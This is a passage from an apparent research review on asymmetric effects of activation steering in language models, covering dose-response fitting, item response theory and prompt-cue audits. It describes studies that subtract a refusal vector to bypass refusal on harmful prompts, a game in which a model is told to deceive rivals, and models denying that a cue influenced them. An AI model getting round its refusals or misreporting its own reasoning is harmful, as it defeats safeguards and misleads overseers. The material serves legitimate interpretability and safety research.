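A change in baseline didn't explain the difference between the settings either. In the first version of the paper, Pinto fitted a model based on the work of Bigelow and colleagues, in which the setting changes only the baseline log-odds. For steering Qwen2.5-7B towards refusal, the fitted model's prediction was wrong by 67 points. One possible reason is that it's hard to estimate the midpoint from a baseline near zero. In the invented example above, the baselines of 0.2% and 1.8% would be hard to tell apart in 200 answers, but the midpoints differ enough to change the effect at a dose of 5 by 45 points.

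### Adding and subtracting a refusal vector

Pinto's revised paper calls its two types of steering "induce", which raises refusal, and "bypass", which lowers it. Both use a refusal direction computed the same way, from the difference between harmful and harmless prompts. But Pinto records doses as magnitudes and fits the two types differently, using the change from the baseline for the induce curves and the refusal rate itself for the bypass curves. The two types are therefore not a direct comparison of opposite signs.

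The requests also differ, because the induce experiments use harmless ones, which a model normally accepts, while the bypass experiments use harmful ones, which it normally refuses. Each push therefore has plenty of room to change the refusal rate, but one starts from a low rate and the other from a high one. In the first version, Qwen2.5-7B's agent-to-chat ratio was at least 3.68 for inducing refusal at a dose of 24, and 1.45 for bypassing it at a dose of 16. The first ratio is a lower bound because induced refusal in the agent setting had almost reached 100%. Given this limit and the different requests and doses, the ratios don't show that adding the vector is more effective than subtracting it.

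*What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) uses a single vector in three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, adding it to induce refusal and subtracting it to induce compliance. It tests adding the vector on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, and subtracting it on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, so the prompts change along with the steering direction. A fair comparison would test both directions on the same borderline requests, ideally ones that the unsteered model refuses about half the time.

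### The coherence limit

At high enough doses, the model's output becomes incoherent and scores for the trait become unreliable. Pinto excluded one of the eight fits for this reason. The curve for steering OLMo-2-7B towards refusal inverted after coherence collapsed, so its fitted midpoint no longer described the onset of refusal. If Pinto had kept this fit, it would have counted as another upward shift.

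The same cell shows how broken output can distort a fit. Pinto's program fitted only coherent answers. At a dose of 43, none of the 200 chat answers was coherent, so the chat curve has no point at that dose. In the agent setting, two answers were coherent. That was too few for the program to estimate the point's uncertainty, and a default setting then gave the point the greatest weight in the fit.

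Coherence needs its own dose-response curve. Pinto fits one and compares the dose at which coherence has half collapsed with the midpoint of the behavioural curve. If the behavioural midpoint comes well before the collapse, researchers can interpret it. They need to make this comparison separately for each steering direction. In *Steering at the Source*, amplifying a persona made the text incoherent at smaller doses than suppressing it did, so a range that is symmetric in α can leave the text coherent on the negative side but go far past the point of collapse on the positive side.

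The coherence limit can also cut off a curve before it levels out. In *Same recipe, different curves*, the blogger bamdad steered several models and found that the effect in Qwen2.5-7B peaked at a middling dose and reversed beyond the coherence limit. In Llama-3.1-8B the effect kept rising until the text broke down, at roughly three to four times the normalised dose. A fitted upper limit for a curve like Llama's is an extrapolation, because no usable dose reaches it. The post also reports a flat curve for formality in Mistral-7B. A stability check showed that the vector was noise, although the flat curve had made the model appear to resist steering.

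### Reading a signed sweep

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) reports the effects of a range of positive and negative steering doses. The study is about probes, simple classifiers that read a fact from a model's activations. In the study's game, the prompt gives Gemma-2-9B a secret bit, 0 or 1, and tells it to deceive rivals who ask for it. Jayabahu trained a probe to read the bit, then used the probe's direction as a steering vector at layer 32. The doses are multiples of the median length of the residual stream at that layer.

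The behaviour measured is the share of truthful answers on the 504 rival trials in which the bit was 1. Some of these counts can be calculated from the published rates.

| Dose | Truthful answers | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| −1.37 | 184 | 0.365 |
| −0.69 | 185 | 0.367 |
| 0 | 211 | 0.419 |
| +0.69 | 264 | 0.524 |
| +1.37 | 217 | 0.431 |

Jayabahu's summary gives a rate of 0.365 at the negative end, 0.419 at the baseline and 0.524 at +0.69. The negative dose is twice the size of the positive one, so the fall of 5.4 points and the rise of 10.5 are not a like-for-like comparison, though they suggest that positive steering works better. The doses are unequal because they mark the ends of the range over which the rate rises steadily, and the largest positive dose failed.

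At matched doses of 0.69, the rise is still 10.5 points and the fall is 5.2, so the unequal doses make little difference here. At matched doses of 1.37, the rise is only 1.2 points and the fall is 5.4. Positive steering therefore looks twice as strong as negative steering at the smaller dose but less than a quarter as strong at the larger one. A test at only one pair of doses would have missed this reversal.

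Jayabahu attributes the drop at +1.37 to the degradation that large doses usually cause, and counts the full curve as a failure under the study's criteria, which include a rate that keeps rising. Degradation is plausible, but this sweep can't confirm it because the study records only which of the two permitted answers has the higher probability. The model therefore always appears to give a valid answer, even at doses where its free text might be gibberish.

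The data can't determine a four-parameter curve either. On the negative side, the rate levelled off near 0.365, which gives a lower limit. On the positive side, it began to fall without first levelling off, so the upper limit is unknown, and so is the midpoint, which depends on it.

The size of the difference at ±0.69, where the rise exceeds the fall by 5.4 points, is also uncertain. If the three rates came from independent samples, the standard error of that difference would also be about 5.4 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The doses share the same trials, so a paired analysis would normally be more precise, but it is impossible here because Jayabahu kept only the overall rates and not the answer to each trial.

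On the other 496 rival trials, where the bit was 0, the model never answered truthfully at any positive or negative dose. Including them would have roughly halved every change in the table without altering its pattern.

A second vector in the same study gives a clearer result. Jayabahu obtained it from a probe trained only on trials with allies, to whom the model tells the truth. It reduced truthful answers from 211 to 81 at −0.69 and increased them to 432 at +0.69. The rise of 43.8 percentage points exceeds the fall of 25.8 by more than three standard errors, even without pairing. The drop to 81 also shows that the first vector's lower limit of 0.365 came from that vector, not from the model or the test.

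The ratio between the two vectors' effects depends on the dose, as it did in Pinto's experiment. A vector's effect here is the difference between the rates at +α and −α. The second vector had 3.6 times the effect of the first at a dose of 0.34 and 4.4 times at 0.69. At layer 24 it had 2.3 times the effect at 0.46, but from 0.92 upwards both vectors controlled the answer completely, so the ratio was 1. Jayabahu therefore reports which vector was stronger but does not give a general multiplier.

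For the second vector at layer 32, the baseline is 42%, which is near enough to the middle that a ceiling or floor can't explain much of the asymmetry. The asymmetry remains in log-odds, where the rise is 2.1 and the fall is 1.3. But each trial counts only as truthful or false. If more trials started just below the threshold for a truthful answer than just above it, equal pushes inside the network would still change more answers in one direction than the other.

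## Can item response theory separate a test's ceiling from the model's?

Jayabahu's truthful-or-false rates can't show how close the model was to changing its answer on any one trial. Item response theory (IRT) estimates this from the pattern of answers. *Item Response Theory* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes it as one of the most popular tools in psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement, where researchers use it to score exams and link one test to another. An IRT model explains each answer by the respondent's level of a hidden trait and the properties of the question, or item. This distinguishes a ceiling in the test, which is a property of the items, from a limit on how far steering can move the language model's trait level.

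### The two-parameter model

A common version is the two-parameter logistic model,

P = σ(a(θ − b))

where P is the probability of the answer that shows the trait, θ is the respondent's level of the trait, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination. Trait levels and difficulties lie on the same scale, and P is 50% when θ = b. Discrimination sets how steeply P rises around that point. For a behaviour such as sycophancy, difficulty means how much of the trait it takes to produce the behaviour. Praising a decent poem is an easy item, and agreeing that 2 + 2 = 5 is a hard one.

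*Measurement Induced Confounding* (Perrett and Kanopka, 2026) lists three assumptions behind the model. P must always rise with θ, a single trait must drive the answers, and for a given θ the answers to different items must be independent. Steering can break all three. Strong doses can lower a score by damaging the text, a vector can change the tendency to agree along with the trait, and a vector that favours the letter A will move every item whose target answer is A.

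Suppose an unsteered model with θ = 0 answers three items, each with a = 1. The table shows the changes in percentage points when steering raises or lowers θ by 1.5. The last column shows the changes when a weaker push raises θ by 0.5.

| Difficulty b | Baseline | θ rises by 1.5 | θ falls by 1.5 | θ rises by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 95.3% | +3.6 | −13.5 | +1.8 |
| 0 | 50.0% | +31.8 | −31.8 | +12.2 |
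| 3 | 4.7% | +13.5 | −3.6 | +2.8 |

On a test made only of easy items, negative steering would seem to work nearly four times as well as positive steering, although both move θ equally far. Using only hard items would give the opposite result. Averaged over all three items, the rise and the fall are both 16.3 points.

The hard item also helps distinguish a ceiling from steering that is weaker in one direction. On the easy item, a small gain and a large loss could come from equal pushes or from a weak positive push. On the hard item, equal pushes produce a gain much larger than the loss. If positive steering moves θ only a third as far as negative steering, the gain is smaller than the loss, despite 95 points of room to rise. A single average would hide this difference, which is visible when items are scored separately because they place the model at several points on the S-shaped curve at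 every dose.

Some tests need a third parameter, c, for the score a model would get by guessing. On a four-option quiz, c is about 0.25, and the curve becomes c + (1 − c)σ(a(θ − b)). For an item with a = 1 and b = 0, moving θ from 0 to 1.5 raises the rate from 62.5% to 86.3%, and moving it to −1.5 lowers the rate to 38.7%. Converting those rates directly to log-odds gives a rise of 1.33 and a fall of 0.97, a false asymmetry that comes only from guessing.

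### Where a test can detect change

An item provides most information about θ when its outcome is uncertain. For the two-parameter model, the information is

I = a²P(1 − P)

which peaks at a²/4 when θ = b. Information adds up over items, and the standard error of θ is roughly one divided by the square root of the total. In the three-item example, the middle item provides 0.25 units and each of the others 0.045. Here are the standard errors for two tests of 100 items with a = 1, assuming that the researcher already knows the item parameters:

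| State of the model | All items have b = −3 | All items have b = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered (θ = 0) | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| θ raised by 1.5 | 0.96 | 0.26 |
| θ lowered by 1.5 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

On the easy test, the standard error is 1.07 for the estimated rise of 1.5 and 0.54 for the estimated fall, so only the fall would normally be statistically significant. IRT corrects the expected sizes of the two effects here, but it can't make up for the information lost near the test's ceiling. About a third of the time, the positively steered model would show the trait on all 100 items, which would make the best-fitting θ infinite.

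*An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) shows the same loss in a simulation. The average ability of the simulated test-takers was increased until about a quarter answered every item correctly. Among the top fifth, the rank correlation used to judge the estimates fell from 0.545 to 0.276, and the number of distinct estimates fell from 369 to about 43. A scale with fixed limits did no better than ordinary IRT, because no method can separate people whose answers are identical.

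The remedy is to add items whose difficulty is near the trait levels of interest. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) automated the selection of such items. They estimated item parameters from the results of 102 language models, then tested other models during training, choosing each next item to be the most informative at the current estimate of θ. Late in OLMo2-7B's training, its accuracy on 500 random questions from HellaSwag, a commonsense benchmark, had stopped improving, but its ability as estimated from 500 questions chosen this way kept rising.

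On short tests, choosing better items made scores rise more steadily over training, but IRT scoring alone made almost no difference. Hofmann and colleagues measured how consistently scores rose using a rank correlation. With ten random items per benchmark, the correlation was 0.47 for accuracy and 0.48 for IRT scores, and with ten chosen items it was 0.76. IRT scoring of ten random items did make scores fluctuate less during training and better predict a model's rank on related benchmarks. But rescoring a steering test with IRT may do little about a ceiling if the test has few informative items.

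Steering moves θ, so which items are informative depends on the dose. A test for pushes of about 1.5 in either direction needs item difficulties that range from at least 1.5 below the unsteered θ to 1.5 above it. But difficulty is hard to estimate at the extremes. Hofmann and colleagues note that items no model in their sample had solved all received effectively the same maximum difficulty. A steering test therefore needs some respondents that show the trait on the hardest items and some that don't show it on the easiest.

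### Rating scales and judges

The graded response model extends IRT to ratings. It gives each step of the scale its own difficulty:

P(rating ≥ k) = σ(a(θ − bₖ))

A five-point item therefore works like four yes-or-no items with the same discrimination. Suppose a = 1, the unsteered model has θ = 0, and the steps are at −3, −1, 1 and 3. The average rating is 3.0, and moving θ by 1.5 changes it by 0.72 in either direction. If the steps are instead at −4, −3, −2 and −1, 73% of the unsteered model's answers already get the top mark. The average is then 4.55, and the same shift in θ raises it by 0.33 or lowers it by 0.80. So a rating scale whose steps are too easy can create an asymmetry.

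When a language model does the rating, its own tendencies affect the score. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine language models rate social media comments for hate speech. They used a related statistical model that includes each rater's severity, so that a rater's harshness isn't mistaken for a difference in the text. On the items about dehumanisation, violence and genocide, the steps between marks were out of order, so a higher mark did not consistently require a more hateful comment. The raters still agreed well on the violence item, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure of agreement) of 0.758. Agreement between raters is therefore not enough to show that a steering scale works. Merging neighbouring marks may restore the order, and a researcher could merge bands of a 0–100 trait score in the same way.

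### Pushes that researchers have measured

Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, used a graded response model to measure the effect of a prompt. They gave nine language models 50 invented personas each and had them respond to 60 personality statements twice, first with an instruction to answer honestly and then with an instruction to make the best possible impression. The second instruction shifted the estimated traits in the socially desirable direction by a statistically significant amount in all 45 combinations of language model and trait.

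The researchers then paired the same statements so that both in a pair were about equally desirable, and asked which was more accurate and by how much. Only four of the 45 shifts remained significant. The paired test collected 30 answers instead of 60, which reduces precision, but the estimated effects were also much smaller. The apparent size of a push in θ can therefore depend heavily on the kind of item, even with an IRT model. The researchers didn't instruct models to make a bad impression, so the experiment can't show whether models move as easily in that direction.

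The closest precedent for activation steering comes from signal detection theory, which separates how well someone tells two situations apart from how ready they are to say yes. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, asked models whether using a tool was wise, for example a humidifier in a very dry room. A fixed rule gave every question an evidence score ΔU from −3 to 3. They fitted

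P(yes) = σ(a(ΔU − τ))

where a is sensitivity and τ, the criterion, is the evidence at which the model says yes half the time. This is a two-parameter model with the same discrimination for all items, −ΔU as the difficulty and −τ as the trait.

Steering moved the criterion towards acting in all five models that Dong and colleagues tested on a separate tool-use benchmark. Mistral-Small-24B, for example, went from calling the tool on 37% of questions to calling it on 55%. They considered only steering strengths that kept sensitivity within 25% of its original value, so the stable sensitivity is partly a result of that choice. They also trained models to imitate their steered versions. On another benchmark, the resulting version of Mistral was already near the ceiling for necessary calls, using the tool on nearly every question that needed it. The push towards acting could therefore add little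 except unnecessary calls, and accuracy fell by about ten points.

Dong and colleagues' results also show that items that look graded to a person may not be graded for a model, so difficulty has to be estimated from answers. They designed seven levels of evidence, but the models' rate of saying yes jumped between −1 and 0 and was otherwise nearly flat. No model said yes reliably more often at +3 than at +1.

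Other studies have varied steering strength across negative and positive values but scored the answers directly. Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, used strengths from −2 to +2 and recorded the model's probability-weighted average answer to each questionnaire item. In Llama 8B Instruct, steering along one trait changed answers about other traits in a pattern that correlated weakly with human data (0.28), after the researchers removed shifts common to whole rows and columns of the results. Blas and colleagues scored the answers with a classifier and converted its output to a 1–5 scale. Neither approach separates the steered trait from the difficulty of the items.

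### A proposed test of opposite pushes

No published study appears to have fitted an IRT model to both signs of a steering sweep and tested whether their effects are equal. Such a test could use the two-slope idea from the dose-response curves, but apply it to the trait:

θ(α) = θ₀ + k₊α for α ≥ 0

with k₋ in place of k₊ when α is negative. Here θ₀ is the unsteered trait level, and k₊ and k₋ are how far one unit of positive or negative steering moves θ. The items keep the same a and b at every dose.

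A researcher would fit the model once with k₊ = k₋ and once with the two free to differ. If letting them differ raises the log-likelihood (the log of the probability that the model assigns to the data) by more than 1.92, the usual 5% test rejects equality. This threshold assumes independent answers, so it would be safer to resample whole items and calculate a confidence interval for k₊/k₋. A wide interval that includes 1 means the test couldn't settle whether the effects are equal.

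After fitting the straight lines, the researcher should also estimate θ separately at each dose, without assuming a straight line, and plot the estimates. If θ keeps rising while the rate on easy items levels off, the ceiling is in the test. If θ levels off, and the rate on hard items also levels off while it still has room to rise, the limit is in the model. Unequal k₊ and k₋ would still not identify the mechanism, because either an offset in normalisation or a difference between the two signs could produce them.

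An asymmetry between the upward and downward shifts is harder to detect than either shift alone. With 100 items at b = 0 and one answer per item at each dose, a shift of 1.5 has a standard error of 0.33. The difference between the two shifts has a standard error of 0.54, because any error in the unsteered θ makes one shift look larger and the other smaller. If the upward shift were half the size of the downward one, a study of this size would usually miss the asymmetry. Four times as many items would halve the standard error.

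Estimating the item parameters, θ and the steering coefficients together would be better than calculating θ first and treating it as exact. Perrett and Kanopka found that treating estimated traits as exact in observational studies biased the estimated effects and made their intervals misleading. In a steering study, the estimates of θ would be least precise near a ceiling, where the comparison between positive and negative steering matters most.

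The coefficients may also vary between prompts or personas. *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes* (2025) simulated a treatment whose effect on a trait varied between people, with a mean increase of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. An IRT model with a single effect for everyone gave substantially biased estimates. A steering study that uses many personas should therefore let k₊ and k₋ vary by persona.

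### Has the trait changed, or only some items?

A sycophancy vector might make a model praise poems more without making it agree with false claims. The average score would rise, but describing this as a general change in sycophancy would be wrong. To detect it, the model needs a term for each item's own change:

P = σ(a(θ(α) − b − d(α)))

where d(α) is how much harder or easier steering at α makes that item, beyond the shift in θ.

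*Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRIs) on Depression* (2024) uses this approach to study whether a drug affects some symptoms more than others. It estimates the general effect of treatment and the item-specific effects in one logistic model. Testing every item separately would produce many false alarms and make the overall effect hard to interpret.

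One can measure item-specific changes only relative to other items. Psychologists therefore choose anchor items, which they assume keep the same parameters, and use them to align the scales. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) applied this method to translated benchmarks. It used as anchors the quarter of items whose difficulty rank varied least between languages, then tested whether each remaining item was harder or easier than the anchors implied. Translation shifted 48.3% of the maths items and 31.8% of the items from a multilingual version of MMLU.

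The same method would suit steering because a uniform shift in θ leaves the difficulty ranks unchanged, so the anchors should be items that move together, even if they move a lot. A researcher should choose the anchors on one set of runs, test the remaining items on another, and check both steering directions. If a few items produce all of the positive effect while most items share the negative one, the two directions are changing different things.

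In *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) offer a way to find such groups without specifying them in advance. Their statistical model places language models and items on a map, and subtracts the distance between a language model and an item from the log-odds of a correct answer. They fitted it to 1,348 language models and 5,761 reasoning questions. Nearby items often had the same correct answer, such as "Yes" or "No", which suggests that the language models differed in their preferences for particular answers as well as in ability. Two language models had totals only 14 answers apart, but removing the estimated contribution of these preferences moved their ranks hundreds of places in opposite directions. If steering only shifted the trait, a steered model should stay near its original position on such a map.

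A change shared by all items is harder to detect, because the formula contains only the difference between θ and b. Raising θ by 1 has the same effect as making every item easier by 1. If every target answer is "yes", a vector that merely favours that word will look like a change in the trait. Reversing some questions, as psychologists do to detect agreement bias, separates the two effects. Dong and colleagues did this and found that four of the 16 models they tested were reluctant to act almost entirely because they preferred the word "No".

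### The scale and the respondents

The trait has no natural zero or unit. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) shows that shifting or stretching θ, with matching changes to the items, leaves every predicted probability the same. For example, θ and b can be doubled if a is halved. A researcher can set the unsteered model to zero and fix the unit by setting the average log of a to zero. The ratio k₊/k₋ is then a better summary than the difference because it doesn't depend on the unit.

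These choices must stay the same across the whole sweep. If a researcher fitted each dose separately and set the average θ to zero every time, the effect of steering would disappear from θ and show up as a change in item difficulty. Fitting all doses together, with common anchors, avoids this. Even then, the ratio depends on the assumption that item curves are logistic. Stretching only the upper half of the θ scale and bending the item curves to match would give the same fit but a larger k₊.

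The remaining difficulty is finding respondents. An unsteered model provides only one log-odds per item, a(θ − b), which isn't enough to work out a and b separately. Asking the same question 1,000 times measures that number more precisely, but as Takayama and Shimizu point out, it doesn't create 1,000 independent respondents. Steering the model to different levels of θ provides variation, but using the same sweep to estimate all the item parameters makes it harder to tell an unusual item from an item-specific effect of steering.

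It is safer to estimate each item's difficulty and discrimination from many unsteered models, or from one model playing many personas, and then check that the items behave the same way under steering. The discrimination estimates may be less reliable than the difficulty estimates. When Dhar and colleagues compared item rankings between languages on translated maths questions, agreement on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.53 for difficulty but only 0.19 for discrimination. A cautious analyst would therefore also fit a version in which all items have the same discrimination and check whether the asymmetry remains.

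In simulations by Takayama and Shimizu, adding respondents whose answer probabilities were available improved the item estimates more efficiently than adding respondents with only right-or-wrong answers. Researchers who steer open models can usually read these probabilities. If they test just one model, though, k₊/k₋ describes only that model and vector, however many times they repeat the questions.

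## Does any asymmetry remain after correcting for baseline and scale?

An asymmetry remains after both corrections only if it appears in log-odds on questions where the unsteered model favours neither answer. Prompt cues often produce such asymmetries. There is less evidence from steering vectors, because few experiments compare +α with −α from a neutral baseline. Jayabahu's experiment with the second vector, which had a baseline of 42%, is one of the closest to such a comparison.

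### Matched prompt cues

Blandfort and colleagues gave models each choice with no cue, with a cue favouring option A, and with the matching cue for option B. They used seven kinds of cue, including a survey result, the user's preference, and worked examples in which the same group is always chosen. In the triage task, the model chose which of two groups of people to save. They tested all 100 combinations of group sizes from one to ten, eight times each, and swapped the order of the options half the time. A model that simply saves the larger group, or picks whichever option comes first, therefore counts as neutral between the groups.

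The strength of a cue is the change it causes in the log-odds of the option it favours:

s(A) = ln(odds of A with a cue for A) − ln(odds of A with no cue)

and likewise for B. The asymmetry is s(B) − s(A). The paper illustrates this with invented numbers:

| Condition | Saves the young | Saves the old |
|---|---|---|
| No cue | 60% | 40% |
| Cue for the young | 80% | 20% |
| Cue for the old | 55% | 45% |

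The strength of the cue is ln(80/20) − ln(60/40) = 0.98 for the young and ln(45/55) − ln(40/60) = 0.20 for the old. The asymmetry is −0.78, so this model is much easier to push towards saving the young, although without a cue it chooses them only 60% of the time.

Blandfort and colleagues ran the audit on five model families. They called a baseline neutral if a statistical test couldn't distinguish it from 50%.

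| Result | Triage | BBQ | DailyDilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral conditions with significant asymmetry | 44.4% | 39.3% | 8.8% |
| The same, corrected for multiple tests | 43.0% | 28.6% | 3.4% |
| Correlation between baseline preference and asymmetry | +0.26 | −0.37 | −0.36 |
| Significant effects that backfired | 17.7% | 10.5% | 0.2% |

If no model had any real asymmetry, about 5% of the uncorrected tests would be significant by chance. The rates for triage and BBQ are far above that, and they stayed similar under stricter definitions of a neutral baseline. Random variation between runs is also an unlikely cause, because repeating the unsteered runs changed the choice rate by only 1 to 3 percentage points on average, while the cues changed it by 12 to 18.

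The rate for DailyDilemmas is close to chance. Each option in that benchmark stands for a different value, and the cue is less direct because it names the value without mentioning the option. A 50% baseline also means less when the two options aren't interchangeable.

The size of the baseline preference explained 16% of the variation in the size of the asymmetry when the researchers pooled all three benchmarks, and only 7–12% within each one. On BBQ and DailyDilemmas, models were easier to push away from the option they already preferred, as one would expect near a ceiling, but on triage they were easier to push further towards it, which a ceiling can't explain.

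These results don't fully remove the effect of the baseline, because each choice rate is an average over dilemmas. Suppose a model chooses A 99% of the time in 40% of the dilemmas and 17.3% of the time in the rest, so its average is 50%. Suppose also that one cue adds exactly 1 to the log-odds on every dilemma and the opposite cue subtracts 1. The average rises to 61.6% or falls to 43.2%, a rise of 0.47 or a fall of 0.27 in log-odds. This would appear as an asymmetry in the audit even though the cues were equally strong on every dilemma. The effect requires a lopsided mix of dilemmas, which the balanced group sizes make less likely in triage, but it could account for some of the significant results. Calculating the log-odds separately for each pair of group sizes would show how many.

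### Cues that backfire

Backfires, where a cue lowers the probability of the option it was meant to favour, are stronger evidence of asymmetry because neither averaging nor a change of scale can produce them. If a cue raised the probability of an option on every dilemma, it would also raise the average.

Blandfort and colleagues also ran small pilots in more realistic settings, using GPT-5.2 with reasoning turned off. Each row of this table follows one of the two options.

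| Decision | Option | No cue | Cue for it | Cue for its rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency triage | Patients arriving on foot from a bus terminal | 47% | 81% | 88% |
| Wildfire evacuation | The wealthier area | 14% | 48% | 33% |
| Visa processing | Applicants who list a parish council | 89% | 11% | 98% |

In the emergency example, the baseline is almost neutral and both cues push the model strongly towards the patients on foot. The even part of the response is 1.84 in log-odds and the odd part is only −0.27. Both wildfire cues also push the choice towards the same option. Each visa cue instead moves the choice away from the group it recommends. That response is mostly reversed and only partly asymmetric.

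The main experiment probably contains both symmetric reversals and asymmetric responses. For GPT-5.2 without reasoning, 73% of significant effects on BBQ and 75% on triage were backfires, while DeepSeek hardly ever backfired. Since a reversed response can still be symmetric, the backfire rate overstates how often responses are asymmetric. But backfires also depended on the direction of the push. Among triage conditions with a clear baseline preference, 26.1% of significant effects were backfires when the cue opposed the preference, compared with 13.1% when it agreed.

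### Why steering vectors may behave differently

A model can recognise a cue as an attempt at influence and react against it. Blandfort and colleagues asked models afterwards whether anything in the prompt was meant to influence them. In 78% of the significant backfire trials, the model identified the cue and denied that it had affected the choice. DeepSeek had few triage backfires, and in those it usually admitted that the cue had pushed it the other way. In the written reasoning for backfires, models often objected to discrimination and then overcorrected.

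Cues with matching wording can also differ in strength. A request to favour the rich may sound less acceptable than the same request on behalf of the poor, and the design doesn't ensure that the two are equally persuasive. Reasoning also affected cues differently, more than tripling the effect of worked examples on both triage and BBQ but reducing the effect of social pressure on triage by about two thirds.

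A steering vector contains no text, so it may avoid the asymmetries that arise when a model rejects a sentence on moral grounds. Later layers can still respond unequally to adding and subtracting the same vector, so finding out whether any asymmetry remains requires experiments with steering vectors.

### Steering towards and away from English

The most consistent asymmetry in activation steering is the advantage Srivastav found for steering towards English. The table gives success rates for all eight settings that included English. An output counts as a success if it scored at least 0.8 for the target language without heavy repetition.

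| Model | Other language | Away from English | Towards English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-2B | Chinese | 0.288 | 0.518 |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | Chinese | 0.066 | 0.825 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Chinese | 0.147 | 0.462 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Chinese | 0.137 | 0.365 |
| Gemma-4-12B | Chinese | 0.209 | 0.345 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Chinese | 0.111 | 0.464 |
| Qwen 3.5-2B | Spanish | 0.232 | 0.447 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Spanish | 0.202 | 0.359 |

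The baselines aren't equal because each direction starts from a different language, and the model may stay in one more consistently than in the other. Qwen 3.5-2B wrote almost no Chinese in response to English prompts, but only 89% of the characters in its answers to Chinese prompts were Chinese.

The scale also favours English in the Chinese experiments. The score is the share of characters in the target script, and good Chinese answers often contain names in Latin letters, while English answers rarely contain Chinese characters. If ordinary Chinese answers score about 0.89, they only narrowly pass the 0.8 threshold. The scoring can't be the whole explanation, because the Spanish experiments used a language classifier and showed the same asymmetry.

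The two directions differ more in how many settings work than in how far steering can go. All four of the larger models on which Srivastav ran a full sweep reached complete control in both directions for at least one combination of layer and strength. The table pools every combination, so a direction in which the text breaks down sooner also gets a lower share.

One likely cause is that these models fall back on English when disturbed. Random vectors of the same length as the steering vector moved some of the larger Qwen models noticeably towards English. In Qwen 3.5-2B, removing the language component at the last layer, without pushing towards either language, cut the share of Chinese characters from 89% to 18%. A shift towards English that occurs whatever the direction of the disturbance is an even part of the response, so it adds to a push towards English and works against a push away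 from it. This fallback to English would also explain why neither direction had a consistent advantage between Chinese and Spanish.

A proper test would need prompts that the unsteered model answers in each language about half the time, such as prompts that mix the two languages. Subtracting the average effect of random vectors would then show how much of the asymmetry comes from the language direction.

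### One vector on different questions

A log-odds scale corrects for the baseline only if steering adds the same amount to the log-odds wherever the model starts. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that the amount sometimes depends on the starting point. The paper defines an answer basin as all the texts that lead to the same answer, and its mass as their total probability. If a model can reach "42" by ten chains of reasoning, all ten belong to one basin.

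They built a vector from the activations for correct answers minus those for wrong answers, then added it to Gemma-3-4B on questions from BBQ and SafetyBench, a multiple-choice safety test. The vector was meant to favour correct answers, but it raised the log-probability more for whichever answer started with the higher probability, whether that answer was correct or wrong.

The researchers controlled for the baseline by separating the two kinds of question. They measured log-probability per token, which has a maximum of zero. The preferred answer will usually start closer to that maximum, so a ceiling would make their result less likely. However, they report this experiment for only one model, with strengths from 0 to 0.10. It shows that the effect of adding the vector depends on where the model starts, but they never subtracted the vector, so the experiment doesn't compare opposite directions.

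If subtracting the vector has the opposite effect to adding it, subtraction would weaken whatever preference the model already has. The vector would then appear to work as intended in both directions on a test made mostly of questions the model gets right, and to work backwards in both on a test made mostly of questions it gets wrong. Using log-odds can't correct for this, because the starting preference changes the vector's effect on the log-odds as well as how far the probability can move.

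Yu and colleagues also found that a vector's direction depends on the questions used to build it. In a two-dimensional projection, vectors built from questions where the correct answer had more mass pointed nearly opposite to vectors built from questions where it had less, although the labels "correct" and "wrong" stayed the same.

Many other vectors also fail on particular questions. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 2 7B on 36 datasets about a model's behaviour and personality. They made vectors from seven types of prompt and compared results on each test question with and without steering. Steering moved the model in the wrong direction on 29–43% of the questions, depending on the type of prompt. The share in individual datasets ranged from 3% to 50%.

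A ceiling is unlikely to explain these failures, because Braun and colleagues measured the difference between two logits, which has no maximum, and compared each question with itself. But they report no results for negative strengths, so we can't tell from their results whether subtracting a vector fails as often as adding it.

The failures were most common where the vector summarised its training examples poorly. When the differences between positive and negative examples pointed in similar directions, steering was stronger and fewer questions moved the wrong way. The follow-up study, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that the lengths of these differences varied about as much in hard-to-steer datasets as in easy ones, so the main problem was their inconsistent direction.

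### Vectors that work backwards

Adding some vectors reduces, on average, the behaviour they should increase, even though they separate the two sets of examples well. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* looked for such vectors in the outputs of individual attention heads, in three models and for five concepts. In 97% of comparisons, one vector in Qwen 2.5 14B scored a text that expressed wealth-seeking higher than one that didn't. Yet the model's wealth-seeking score on multiple-choice questions fell steadily as the researchers added more of the vector, and rose as they subtracted it.

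In the study, adding one of these inverted vectors made later heads respond as if the concept were absent. This response alone was enough to classify 82% of 90 vectors correctly as inverted or regular, before the model had written anything. The researchers then used this response to decide which heads' signs to flip in an existing method that steers many heads at once. Flipping them improved results in 27 of 30 experiments.

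Baseline and scale can't explain this reversal. But the researchers picked the three strongest inverted vectors for each model and concept, so the study gives no estimate of how common they are. It also doesn't show that opposite pushes have unequal effects, because the effect score is the highest result on the negative side minus the lowest on the positive side. A vector that changes behaviour by 0.25 in each direction gets the same score as one that changes it by 0.5 in one direction and not at all in the other.

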